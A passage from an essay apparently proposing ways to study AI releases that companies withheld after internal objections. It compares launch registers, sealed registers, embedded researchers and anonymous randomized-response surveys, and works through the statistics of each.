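| Sealed register of refused releases | Lost records, and memories that change with hindsight | Confidential entries from the company, and an independent keeper | Leave out embarrassing cases, or let lawyers write the entries |
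| Researchers inside companies | Relying on what participants choose to tell outsiders | Meetings, messages and a right to publish | Show them the best teams and hold difficult discussions elsewhere |
| Anonymous repeated surveys | Hearing mainly from people with a grievance or a success to advertise | A way to reach staff, but not necessarily the company's permission | Discourage staff from answering, or tell them what to say |

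A register of planned launches would work much like a clinical trial register, where medical researchers record trials before they have results. Suppose a company registers 50 planned launches in January. By December, 38 have come out, seven are late and five have disappeared from the plans. A researcher now has 12 cases to ask about, even if nobody leaked them. To protect its plans from rivals, the company could publish only a cryptographic hash of the list in January and reveal the list later, as Anthropic did with descriptions of software flaws. The hash would prove that the company had not changed the list, but not that the list was complete.

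A company could still drop doubtful products before registering them, much as teams could withdraw proposals before a formal vote. Registration should therefore begin at a step the company can't easily postpone, such as budget approval. An auditor could then compare the register with the company's accounts.

A sealed register would contain fuller explanations. An archive or university would keep it closed for perhaps five years, until most of the trade secrets in it were out of date. The person who objected and the person who decided should write separate entries soon after the decision, because a single agreed account would probably hide any disagreement. The delay would make candour easier but not guarantee it, since a court might order the keeper to open the register early. Researchers would also have to wait until the register opened to find out whether the entries were useful.

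Researchers inside a company could see things that no register would contain, such as an engineer starting to raise a concern and then deciding not to. This method is the closest to the Springdale study that Bachrach and Baratz admired. But it is slow, so a short stay may miss what the researcher came to see. If a company averts an average of four deployments a year, at random times, a researcher who stays for three months has a 37% chance of seeing none. People may also behave better while someone is watching. A company could most easily game the study by vetoing the final report, so researchers should settle their right to publish, with an exception for trade secrets, before they begin.

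Anonymous surveys are the easiest design to start, since researchers can recruit staff without going through their employers, as Chappidi and Singh did. Researchers should ask staff whether they objected to a release in the past year and what happened next. Repeating the survey every year could reveal changes that incident records would miss, such as staff giving up on objecting. Researchers would need to avoid counting one case five times when five colleagues report it, which is difficult when nobody can name the product.

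Some employees won't trust a promise of anonymity, but a survey can protect them even from the researchers. Each person privately flips a coin, then answers "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. Suppose the question is whether they know of a release that their company stopped because of an internal objection, and 120 of 200 people say yes. About 100 of those answers came from the coin. The remaining 20 came from the 100 or so people who answered truthfully, so about 20% of staff know of such a case. The researchers can't tell which people said "yes" because of the coin. The estimate is less precise than one from direct, truthful answers, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 34%.

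These designs would be more useful together. Sealed registers depend on companies and surveys depend on their staff, so they are less likely to miss the same cases than two collections of press reports. If a register contained 20 cases, a follow-up survey found 15 and five appeared in both, the resulting estimate of 60 cases in total would deserve more confidence than one based on press reports. However, matching the cases would require details that weaken the survey's anonymity, and the estimate would apply only to companies that had agreed to keep a register.
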